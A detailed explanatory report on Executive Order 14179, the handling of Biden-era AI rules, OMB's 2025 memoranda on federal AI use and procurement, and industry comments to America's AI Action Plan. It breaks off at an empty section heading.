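# Executive Order 14179 and the Making of America's AI Action Plan, January to July 2025

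## What did the order do, and what did it leave in place?

Executive Order 14179 is an instruction to US federal agencies that President Donald Trump signed on 23 January 2025, three days after he returned to office. In it he made "global AI dominance" the aim of national policy, started a review of everything agencies had done under President Joe Biden's AI order, and asked for an action plan within 180 days, which his administration released in July 2025 as *America's AI Action Plan*. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order's full text, takes up two pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, compared with 36 for Biden's order.

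An executive order is a directive from the President telling executive branch officials to take or stop some action, which is roughly how Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* defines it. The President has to work within the law as Congress has written it, so an order can't repeal a statute or spend money that Congress has not appropriated. It can put duties on a private company only where a statute already gives the President that power. The next President can cancel an order alone and with immediate effect, as the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Additional Recissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) points out about a later batch of Trump's revocations. Measures that agencies have adopted under an order are harder to undo. A regulation that went through public notice and comment, for instance, generally stays in force until the agency repeals it through the same procedure.

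### What Biden had ordered

Biden signed EO 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), mostly assigns tasks to agencies, with deadlines. Its best-known part extended to private companies.

In section 4.2 Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies that were developing, or meant to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious security risk, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control. A company had to report:

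- its current and planned training runs, and how it protected them;
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and how the company guarded them;
- the results of its red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them.

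The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can supply the national defence. Without that statute or a similar one, Biden could only have asked companies to provide the information voluntarily.

The testing and standards work imposed no such duty on anyone outside government. Biden gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that writes technical standards, 270 days to produce guidelines for red-teaming and a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework. He directed the Energy Department to build tests of whether models could contribute to nuclear, biological or chemical threats. He also wanted agencies to use AI more and to control its risks more tightly, and the White House budget office, OMB, issued two memoranda to carry this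 out.

### Two orders, three days apart

Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, through EO 14148 rather than EO 14179. Section 2 of that order, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), lists 78 Biden orders and memoranda. The AI order is item (ggg), between an order on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Trump justified the revocations by citing diversity programmes, the border and "climate extremism", but gave no reason related to AI.

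EO 14148 also ordered reviews. In section 3(b), Trump told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review everything agencies had done under all 78 documents. In section 3(c), he gave the National Security Advisor 45 days to recommend which Biden-era national security memoranda to rescind. Trump had therefore already ordered a review of actions under the Biden AI order when he signed EO 14179, which added different reviewers and an AI-specific test for judging those actions.

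People often confuse EO 14179 with EO 14148, partly because of how EO 14179 was drafted. Its opening section includes the sentence "This order revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", yet no later section revokes anything by name, and section 5 treats EO 14110 as already revoked. The OECD (2026), in its database of national AI policies, wrongly dates EO 14179 to 20 January and wrongly credits it with revoking the Biden order and all actions under it. Trump made part of the same mistake in December 2025, when he wrote in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that he had revoked his predecessor's policy "pursuant to" EO 14179. In his March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House, he had correctly named EO 14148.

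The mix-up makes the January orders look more sweeping than they were. Cancelling EO 14110 ended a President's instructions to his agencies, but the agencies' surveys, memoranda, guidance and new offices remained on 21 January, and someone had to decide what to do with each.

### EO 14179, section by section

Section 1 states the order's purpose and gives no instructions. Trump wrote that, to keep its lead, the country must develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He defined neither phrase and didn't return to either in the sections that give instructions. The most likely target is the Biden order's principle on equity and civil rights, which used "bias" to mean discrimination in areas such as hiring, housing and health care, whereas Trump seems to mean political slant.

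Section 2, a single sentence, makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. This policy is the standard for everything that follows, but it is loose enough that the result depends on who does the reviewing. A reporting duty takes up companies' time, so a reviewer could call it an obstacle. But Commerce officials had argued in the Federal Register (2024) that they needed those reports to help keep the defence industry internationally competitive, which is close to the opposite conclusion from much the same standard.

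Section 3 borrows the definition of AI from a 2021 statute, the same definition that Biden had used.

In Section 4, Trump assigned the action plan to three White House officials: his science and technology adviser, his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and his national security adviser. They were to coordinate with the economic and domestic policy advisers, the OMB director and any agency heads they thought relevant, and to submit the plan to him within 180 days, by 22 July 2025. He did not require them to consult the public or publish the plan, though the administration later did both.

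The review is in section 5(a), and it works in steps:

1. The same three officials "immediately review" all policies, regulations, orders and other actions that agencies took under EO 14110.
2. With the agency heads, they identify any that "are or may be inconsistent with, or present obstacles to" the dominance policy.
3. The agency heads then "suspend, revise, or rescind" those actions, or propose to do so, as appropriate and as the law allows.
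4. Where that can't happen at once, the agencies grant every exemption that the existing rules permit in the meantime.

The words "or may be" made the order's scope broad. It covered, for example, the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a national security memorandum that Biden had issued to carry out section 4.8 of his order. The order let agencies "propose" changes because an agency often can't drop a regulation on its own. The fourth step was the most powerful because it let an agency stop applying a rule well before a slow repeal was finished, provided the rule allowed exemptions. Trump named no actions for removal and set no deadline for finishing.

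The narrower Section 5(b) gave OMB 60 days, until 24 March 2025, to revise its two memoranda on agencies' use and purchase of AI "as necessary" to fit the dominance policy.

Section 6 contains the usual closing clauses, which are nearly the same as those in EO 14148. Officials must act within existing law and budgets, and the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A company that thought an agency was acting too slowly on a Biden-era rule could not sue under EO 14179, and neither could a civil rights group that thought the agency had gone too far. Both kept any claims they had under other laws.

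The order places no duties on private developers. AGORA's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes the order as applying primarily to government. The order doesn't mention safety testing, so companies could keep testing their models and agencies could keep asking them to. The word "safety" never appears, and "safe" appears once, in the title of Biden's order.

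The review covered only actions taken under EO 14110. Six days before he left office, Biden had signed a separate order, EO 14141, on AI data centres and their power supply. It was neither among the 78 revocations nor covered by section 5(a), and it stayed in force until Trump revoked it on 23 July 2025.

### What became of the work under the Biden order

The reporting requirement had produced one survey and a draft rule. On 26 January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing dual-use foundation models or planning to. In September 2024 it proposed requiring companies to notify it each quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations that they were conducting or planned within six months. They would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. The bureau estimated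 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and that compliance would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. All or virtually all models then in use had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, closed on 11 October 2024, and Trump took office before the bureau had finalized it. No final rule or formal notice of withdrawal has appeared since. In February 2026, a website that pairs proposals with final rules still listed no final rule for this one. The quarterly reporting requirement therefore seems never to have taken effect.

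The government still has the legal authority to require the reports. Trump removed the instruction to collect them, but the Defense Production Act remains law, and the 2012 order that gave the bureau its authority under the Act is not among the 78 he revoked. A Commerce Secretary could probably send another survey. Biden's companion plan to make cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models is in a similar position. It relied on a declared national emergency over malicious cyber activity, and Trump's letter to the Speaker confirms that the emergency remains in effect.

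The AI Safety Institute, the office inside NIST that studied the risks of AI systems and wrote guidance on them, survived under a new name. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) assigns CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI was also to compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in the adversaries' systems, and defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

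Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's core mission was continuing. The trade publication Nextgov took a middle position, reporting in *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) that guidance, testing and evaluations would go on, with more emphasis on the potential of commercial AI. Carvao (2025) argued in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics* that the new name marked a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to speed and competitiveness.

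The task list supports MacKenzie on weapons and hacking, where testing plainly continued, and Carvao on much of the rest. Biden had wanted red-team results on whether a model could replicate itself, and his principles covered discrimination and harm to workers. Lutnick's list includes none of these. It also doesn't mention EO 14179 or the section 5(a) review, so it is unclear whether the renaming came out of that review.

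NIST's guidance was the least vulnerable to EO 14179. The Risk Management Framework is older than the Biden order, which cites it as a step already taken, and companies follow it by choice. Trump's order did not withdraw any NIST document, and Lutnick kept the agency working on guidelines and voluntary standards.

The government does not appear to have published the results of the review, including any list of the actions that the three officials identified. Section 5(a) did not require a public report. Outsiders can see only a few separate outcomes, such as the new OMB memoranda of April 2025, which came from section 5(b).

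EO 14179 stands as Trump signed it. In August 2026, Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, a copy of the relevant part of the US Code with its notes, still printed the order without amendments and marked both of Biden's AI orders as revoked. The following month, Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) says the new order does not require anyone to change documents already issued, and Dickey's *AI by any other name* notes that it left existing legal definitions unchanged for the time being.

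### The argument over revocation

In January 2025, Trump argued that existing policies were barriers to innovation and that removing them would keep the United States ahead. By December 2025 he was calling the Biden order an attempt to "paralyze this industry", and in June 2026, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he credited the removal of "bureaucratic constraints" with tremendous growth and investment. Lutnick said national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation for too long.

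"Paralyze" is hard to accept as a description of what companies had to do by January 2025. The reporting duty amounted to one survey and a draft rule for at most 15 firms, all of which the bureau described as well-resourced technology companies. The criticism is stronger as a worry about where the Biden order was heading. In section 4.3 Biden told agencies to take steps towards making AI security guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure, and one of his principles called for "rigorous regulation". A company reading that in 2023 had good reason to expect binding rules. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, also questioned the reporting rule's reliance on computing thresholds, and training compute is indeed only a rough proxy for what a model can do.

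Those who wanted to keep the safeguards argued first that the government would otherwise lack information about the models. The Bureau of Industry and Security had called the reports vital for ensuring that models were reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and carried limited risk of misuse by foreign adversaries. In its draft rule, the bureau reasoned that the military would come to depend on these models, that an unreliable one could get people killed, and that officials could not judge reliability without seeing how companies had trained and tested them. A voluntary arrangement gives officials only what companies agree to share. NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they left out other frontier developers and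 provided for no public transparency about the tests.

The administration has since partly addressed that concern without restoring the duty. In June 2026 Trump signed EO 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine their most cyber-capable models for 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The Congressional Research Service finds some of the order's tasks similar to those in the Biden order. But participation is voluntary, and the Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline or if the review is too short to find the risks.

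## How did the rules for the government's own use of AI change?

On 3 April 2025, ten days after the deadline in section 5(b) of the order, OMB Director Russell Vought signed two memoranda to the heads of federal agencies. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. They replaced M-24-10 and M-24-18, which OMB had issued under Biden in March and September 2024. All the compliance deadlines run from 3 April. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) incorrectly dates both memoranda to 15 April.

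Vought could not have rescinded the Biden memoranda without replacing them. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025), a comparison in a Berkeley law journal, traces OMB's duty to write such guidance to two statutes, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. Both remained in force after the Biden order was revoked.

### One category instead of two

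M-24-10, or OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), put strict conditions on two kinds of AI. "Rights-impacting" AI affected someone's civil rights, opportunities or access to government services. "Safety-impacting" AI affected human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. M-25-21, or OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), merges the two into "high-impact AI". A system belongs there when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on:

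- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes;
- access to critical government services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets, including classified information.

M-25-21's definition of high-impact AI no longer includes effects on the environment, but it keeps the "principal basis" test from M-24-10. A system can be high-impact even if a human signs off on each decision. It can fall outside the definition if its output plays only a minor part in the decision, but OMB doesn't specify how minor.

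To help agencies classify their systems, OMB lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact. The list has 15 entries, while M-24-10 had 28, with some overlap. It still covers medical diagnosis, crime forecasting, immigration risk assessments, face recognition in public places, government benefits and federal hiring. OMB dropped elections, school and university uses, emotion detection, child protection and copying a person's voice or likeness. An agency may still have to treat one of these dropped uses as high-impact under the general definition, but it no longer has to explain in writing why it hasn't.

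OMB also narrowed the presumption. M-24-10 presumed that a listed use was covered if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. M-25-21 presumes it only if the AI already serves as a principal basis for the decision. Read literally, that is close to circular, since an agency must find most of the definition satisfied before the presumption applies. For example, pre-employment screening is on the list, but in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the stricter category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in* (2026).

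### Seven practices and the ways around them

For each high-impact use, OMB tells agencies to:

1. test the system before deployment and plan for its risks;
2. complete a written impact assessment;
3. monitor its performance and any harmful effects;
4. train the people who operate it;
5. keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
6. offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
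7. let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

An agency had until 3 April 2026, 365 days after the memorandum, to document these practices or safely stop using the system. The M-24-10 deadline had been 1 December 2024, and OMB could extend it by up to a year. Agencies that missed the December 2024 deadline gained another 16 months.

Every agency must have a Chief AI Officer, a post that M-24-10 introduced across the government and M-25-21 keeps. This officer can waive any of the practices for a particular system after finding in writing that the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and must recertify it every year. The agency must publish a summary. These terms are almost unchanged from M-24-10, which also required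 the public summary that Brookings mistakenly presents as new.

Under a new exemption, a pilot is exempt from the seven practices if it is of "limited scale and duration", the Chief AI Officer certifies it, participants can opt in and out when possible, and the agency applies the practices where practicable. OMB set no maximum size or length, so an agency has room to enlarge or prolong a pilot.

M-25-21 doesn't cover AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence work and military command. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the high-impact rules altogether, as they were under Biden.

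### How the rules treat a fraud detector

Suppose a benefits agency buys a model that scores disability claims for signs of fraud, and staff withhold payment on the highest-scoring claims. OMB would presume that this tool is high-impact, because its list of such uses includes fraud detection in government services and the score is a principal basis for withholding payment.

The agency could rebut the presumption by showing that the score matters less than it seems, for example because investigators treat it as one lead among many and decide each case on evidence they gather themselves. An "appropriate agency official" would document this finding and notify the Chief AI Officer, who could overrule it at any time. The agency would also publish a summary. Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could remove a listed use from the category, based on a documented risk assessment, and OMB had to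 be notified within 30 days.

If the presumption stands, the agency tests the model under conditions close to real use. If the vendor withholds its code and training data, testers can submit sample claims and study the scores. The agency then completes an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, how it compares with the existing process, the quality of the data, its cost, and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. M-24-10 had gone further by telling agencies not to use an AI system unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks.

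Once the tool is running, the agency has to monitor it for problems such as a rise in honest claims being held back. A claimant whose payment stops should be able to get a human review and appeal, for which the agency can use its existing appeals process. But M-25-21 doesn't require anyone to tell the claimant that a model flagged the claim. M-24-10 did, and it gave "deeming a transaction fraudulent" as an example, though it said immediate notice could be inappropriate during an active investigation. Without that notice, a claimant may appeal without knowing to contest the model's score. The loss of M-24-10's right to opt out doesn't affect these claimants, because that right never applied to tools used solely against fraud.

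If the agency can't complete one of the practices, it must get a waiver or stop using the tool. The claimant can't use M-25-21 to force it to do either, since OMB says the memo creates no rights for the public.

### Buying AI

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) applies to contracts that result from invitations to bid issued at least 180 days after 3 April 2025, which works out to 30 September, though some commentators give 1 October. It also applies when an agency renews or extends an older contract after that period. OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-24-18, 2024) went further with existing contracts, giving agencies until 1 December 2024 to bring those for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into line.

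OMB wants contracts to permanently bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public agency data, or on the outputs, without the agency's explicit consent. OMB had already recommended nearly the same clause as a "best practice" in M-24-18, although Brookings treats it as a break with the Biden rules. The new version is somewhat firmer because it is part of the data-handling processes that agencies must maintain. It is also narrower, since the earlier clause covered public agency data too.

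Both administrations wanted to avoid vendor lock-in, where an agency stays with a supplier because leaving would cost too much. M-25-22 requires contracts to include terms that reduce this risk, for example by letting the agency move its data and models elsewhere, giving it rights to code written under the contract, or making prices transparent.

The dominance policy shows most clearly in the purchasing rules' preference for American AI. Citing EO 14179, OMB says it is US policy to "maximize" the use of AI developed and produced in the United States. The rules don't define American AI or set a quota or price advantage for it, so they give little help to an official comparing a domestic bid with a cheaper foreign one.

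M-24-18 had also told agencies, where appropriate, to obtain vendors' test results for algorithmic discrimination, and it gave detailed advice on buying face recognition. M-25-22 includes neither, though OMB promised "playbooks" on biometrics and other types of AI. Brookings points out that OMB's memoranda bind agencies and reach contractors only through contract terms or procurement regulations. OMB later added a separate purchasing rule on "unbiased AI".

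### Continuity or change?

Brookings argued in May 2025 that the continuity between the two administrations' memoranda was more striking than the change. The White House, by contrast, had claimed in a fact sheet reproduced by the Benton Institute that the new policies "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction".

On structure, Friedler and Selbst side with Brookings. OMB kept the definition of AI, the Chief AI Officers, the agency governance boards, the public inventories of AI uses and the duty to stop using systems that don't comply. Much of this is older than Biden's presidency. Trump had ordered the inventories in December 2020, in an order on trustworthy AI that neither president has rescinded. The protections for individuals changed more:

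| Subject | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions against a person | Agencies had to tell people when AI use led to one | No such duty |
| Opting out in favour of a human | Agencies had to offer it where practicable, with exceptions | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Discrimination | Agencies had to test for significant disparities between demographic groups | Agencies describe any data on protected classes and monitor for possible breaches of civil rights law |
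| Human review of systems in use | At least once a year, with new tests | Periodic, where feasible |

Some of the cuts may just be tidying. M-25-21 has about 9,700 words, down from 14,700 in M-24-10, and merging two categories makes some passages redundant. Friedler and Selbst concede this but think OMB deliberately weakened the discrimination rules. The words "equity" and "bias" no longer appear. Under M-24-10, agencies had to reduce "harmful bias" even where it was lawful, whereas M-25-21 calls for "appropriate mitigations". Trump has also rejected disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral-looking practice can discriminate through its effects. An algorithm can usually produce unequal results without openly using race, so an agency that follows his view of the law will find less discrimination to correct.

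Friedler has a stake in M-24-10's reputation because she helped write it while working in the Biden White House, but anyone can check these differences in the two texts. Brookings is right about the offices and procedures inside government, but its comparison omits the lost rights to notice and to a human alternative, the changes a benefit claimant would be most likely to feel.

### What agencies had done by April 2026

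Agencies other than the Defense Department and the intelligence services must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* puts the growth at 69%, which fits FedScoop's higher 2024 count of 2,133. The real number is larger, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report off-the-shelf commercial AI in consolidated form. Brookings also warns that agencies compile the inventories themselves and that some offices aren't sure what to include.

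About 13% of the AI uses in the 2024 inventory could affect rights or safety, according to *AI in Action*, a government summary. In 2025 the Department of Veterans Affairs listed 215 high-impact uses, the most of any agency, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*. FedScoop reviewed agencies' plans for complying with M-25-21 and found that some had more elaborate processes than others for deciding which uses counted as high-impact.

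When the deadline passed, reporters for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies what they had done. The results were mixed:

- Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment.
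- The Labor Department listed one high-impact use and said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short.
- NASA said its only high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring protocols and no completed independent review.
- The State Department retired one high-impact use and gave no information about an appeal process for the other two.
- The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements.
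- Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had posted no updated inventories and did not respond.

Waivers were rare. FedScoop describes one, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Energy Department doesn't class as high-impact. Reclassification was an easier way to avoid the requirements for high-impact AI. Energy moved two Microsoft Copilot tools out of the high-impact category, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. Those decisions may well be correct, since an office assistant is seldom a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights, but reclassification also removes all seven duties at once.

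An agency that published no update may still have followed the rules, because it could have documented the practices internally and reported to OMB, but outsiders can't tell. This matters most at Homeland Security, where agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by biometric matching. The department had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that this was no excuse because officials had known the deadline for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, argued that agencies had been able to prepare since March 2024, because M-24-10 had asked for much the same practices.

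The Small Business Administration was among the agencies that identified no high-impact uses. In September 2026 its inspector general concluded that the agency needed an AI governance board and better classifications for high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). M-25-21 had given large agencies until July 2025 to convene such a board.

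## What did AI companies and the public ask for?

On 6 February 2025, two weeks after Trump signed EO 14179, the White House science office, OSTP, asked the public what the action plan should contain. It issued the request with the National Science Foundation and NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research. The request was open-ended, but OSTP had already decided some of the plan's aims. According to NITRD's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), the plan would sustain American dominance and stop "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies.

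The comment period closed on 15 March, and OSTP published 10,068 comments on 24 April. The White House announcement says they came in over seven weeks, but the request was open for just over five. *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan* (2025), which the law firm Mintz wrote before OSTP had released any comments, gives a lower figure. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported at the time that the Federal Register's website gave a count of more than 8,700 on 18 March but displayed no comments, because officials had to review them first. During that review, officials removed duplicates and off-topic submissions, according to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to* (2025). The published total was still higher than the website's count, perhaps because the counter missed comments sent by email, as Anthropic's was.

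OSTP did not have to answer the comments. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, told people in its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) that they were entitled to a "reasoned response". Agencies owe the public something like that when they propose a regulation, but not when they ask for information.

### The companies' positions

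Anthropic (2025) submitted 10 pages on 6 March, and OpenAI (2025) submitted 15 pages on 13 March. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) is also dated 13 March. *The People Have Spoken*, by the Harvard researchers Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), quotes from the submissions of Meta, Microsoft and many others. A dash in the table marks a subject on which it quotes no position.

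| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Federal preemption for companies that join a voluntary programme | No position | Federal preemption for frontier models | Federal preemption |
| Copyright and training data | Protect training as fair use | No position | Protect training on publicly available works | — |
| Chip exports | Looser for most countries, strict for China | Tighter, including for chips designed for China | Lighter burden on US cloud companies | — |
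| Testing of frontier models | Voluntary, through one federal office | Build government capacity now; compulsory if evidence shows critical risks | Model cards and technical reports from developers | — |
| Open-weight models | Support open and closed models; balanced export controls on weights, if any | Export limits on "certain model weights" | — | Promote them; no export controls on them |
| Energy | New transmission lines and special zones with faster permits | 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 | Policy reforms to meet surging demand | — |

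Microsoft focused on getting people to trust and use AI. In the passages that Carvão and colleagues quote, it asked for proper funding for NIST and for defence and intelligence agencies to use American models more, and said it was investing over $50 billion in American AI infrastructure in 2025.

### Relief from state laws

OpenAI counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced by early March. It argued that state rules help China, because a state can enforce them against an American company far more easily than against a Chinese one.

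OpenAI proposed that companies share information with the Commerce Department and let it test their models, through a single "front door" that might be a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute. In return, the companies would get protection from liability, including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state law, so the action plan could not grant that exemption by itself.

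The figure of 781 overstates the burden because it counts proposed bills, and most state bills never pass. California's governor had already vetoed SB 1047, the one bill that OpenAI named. Under the exchange, cooperation that OpenAI called "purely voluntary and optional" would also have replaced duties that a state could enforce.

The National Conference of State Legislatures asked the administration to consult legislators from both parties, GovTech reported. In comments that Mintz quotes, state legislators said their work had created "expertise where little existed in government" and given Congress frameworks to copy.

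Venture capital firms went further than the large companies. True Ventures called state requirements to assess an algorithm's impact a "gut punch to startups". Andreessen Horowitz wanted the government to punish people who do harm with AI and leave developers alone until there was evidence of misuse. This approach works best for harms that a court can put right afterwards, such as fraud. Carvão and colleagues object that society may prefer to prevent some other harms rather than compensate for them.

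### Copyright as a matter of national security

Under the American doctrine of fair use, people can use copyrighted works without permission for certain purposes. In March 2025 the courts were still deciding whether training an AI model was one of them. OpenAI said that it was, because a model learns patterns from works and does not reproduce them for the public. It then added a national security argument:

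1. Access to more data makes models better.
2. Chinese developers will have "unfettered access" to data, including copyrighted works.
3. Without fair use, American developers will have less data.
4. China will therefore win, and "the race for AI is effectively over".

OpenAI wanted the government to weigh in on lawsuits, release more of its own data, and resist foreign rules such as the European Union's, which let rights holders opt out of having their work used.

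A group of Hollywood actors, directors and writers disputed the third step. In comments that Mintz quotes, they said AI companies could keep using the material by "negotiating appropriate licenses with copyright holders". On this view, developers would have to pay for training data but could still get it. OpenAI did not discuss licensing. Google did, describing negotiations with data holders as "often highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy" in a passage that Mintz quotes without naming the company. That is a real difficulty for a developer that trains on much of the public web, but it supports a claim that licensing is expensive and slow, not OpenAI's claim that America would lose.

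The argument would also excuse American companies from almost any rule that slows them down, because Chinese developers can ignore most American laws. And in the same submission, OpenAI accused the Chinese Communist Party of treating violations of American intellectual property as "a feature, not a flaw".

### Testing and severe risks

Anthropic expected "powerful AI" as early as late 2026 or 2027. By this it meant systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. It warned that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at helping with parts of biological weapons development. Anthropic had also tested R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released for free, and found that it answered most questions about making biological weapons even when the user was obviously malicious.

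Anthropic asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, have NIST develop national security tests for powerful models, and give the testers classified computing facilities. It said developers should be required to test for critical national security risks only "if there is evidence" that AI systems pose them. The government would first need the means to gather that evidence.

Anthropic wrote that the theft of a model could "significantly harm" the export control regime. Carvão and colleagues misquote the company as warning that this could "collapse the export control regime".

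OpenAI said that America was approaching artificial general intelligence but gave no date. As evidence of rapid progress, it said that computers used to take 20 years to beat humans on a new benchmark and now take one or two. It mentioned cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats once, in a bullet point asking the government to share classified intelligence with companies. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic said much about losing control of AI, though Anthropic asked for a study of the security needed to keep "sufficient control" over models that act with a high degree of independence.

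CAISI, which replaced the AI Safety Institute, looks much like the version of the institute that OpenAI had proposed. OpenAI had suggested voluntary agreements, comparisons with foreign models and a search for backdoors in those models, and Lutnick assigned all three to CAISI. He may have taken them from OpenAI, but they also suited an administration that distrusted regulation and worried about China.

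### Chips and model weights

Days before he left office, Biden's Commerce Department had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and capped how much computing power the middle tier could buy. Anthropic wanted tighter controls:

- The government should restrict exports of the H20, a chip for the Chinese market. It is weaker than Nvidia's H100 for initial training but very good at generating text, which developers now do on a large scale when they train models by reinforcement learning.
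- Buyers in the middle tier could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a licence. Anthropic wanted a lower limit because smugglers could exploit this one.
- Countries with a high risk of smuggling should sign an agreement with the United States before hosting more than 50,000 American chips in a data centre.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security should get more money for enforcement.

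OpenAI wanted to keep the three tiers, move many more countries into the top one and abolish the caps. It worried that countries unable to buy American technology would build on Chinese systems. Google also wanted looser rules, and complained of "disproportionate burdens on US cloud service providers" in another passage that Mintz quotes without naming the company.

OpenAI and Anthropic were closer on China than their reputations suggest. OpenAI proposed extending the controls to chips needed for large-scale reinforcement learning and for running finished models, the two uses that made Anthropic worry about the H20. Their main dispute was over the countries in the middle, which Anthropic saw mainly as smuggling routes and OpenAI saw as customers.

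The companies also disagreed about export controls on model weights. Anthropic wanted limits on some of them. Meta said controls on open weights would only weaken the United States and help rivals such as China. IBM wanted the government to restrict hardware and leave weights alone, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). These positions match the companies' business interests fairly well, since Meta and IBM release open-weight models and Anthropic does not. But some universities also favoured openness. A joint submission from three Stanford centres put "open innovation" first among its four priorities (Stanford HAI, 2025).

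### Power and government contracts

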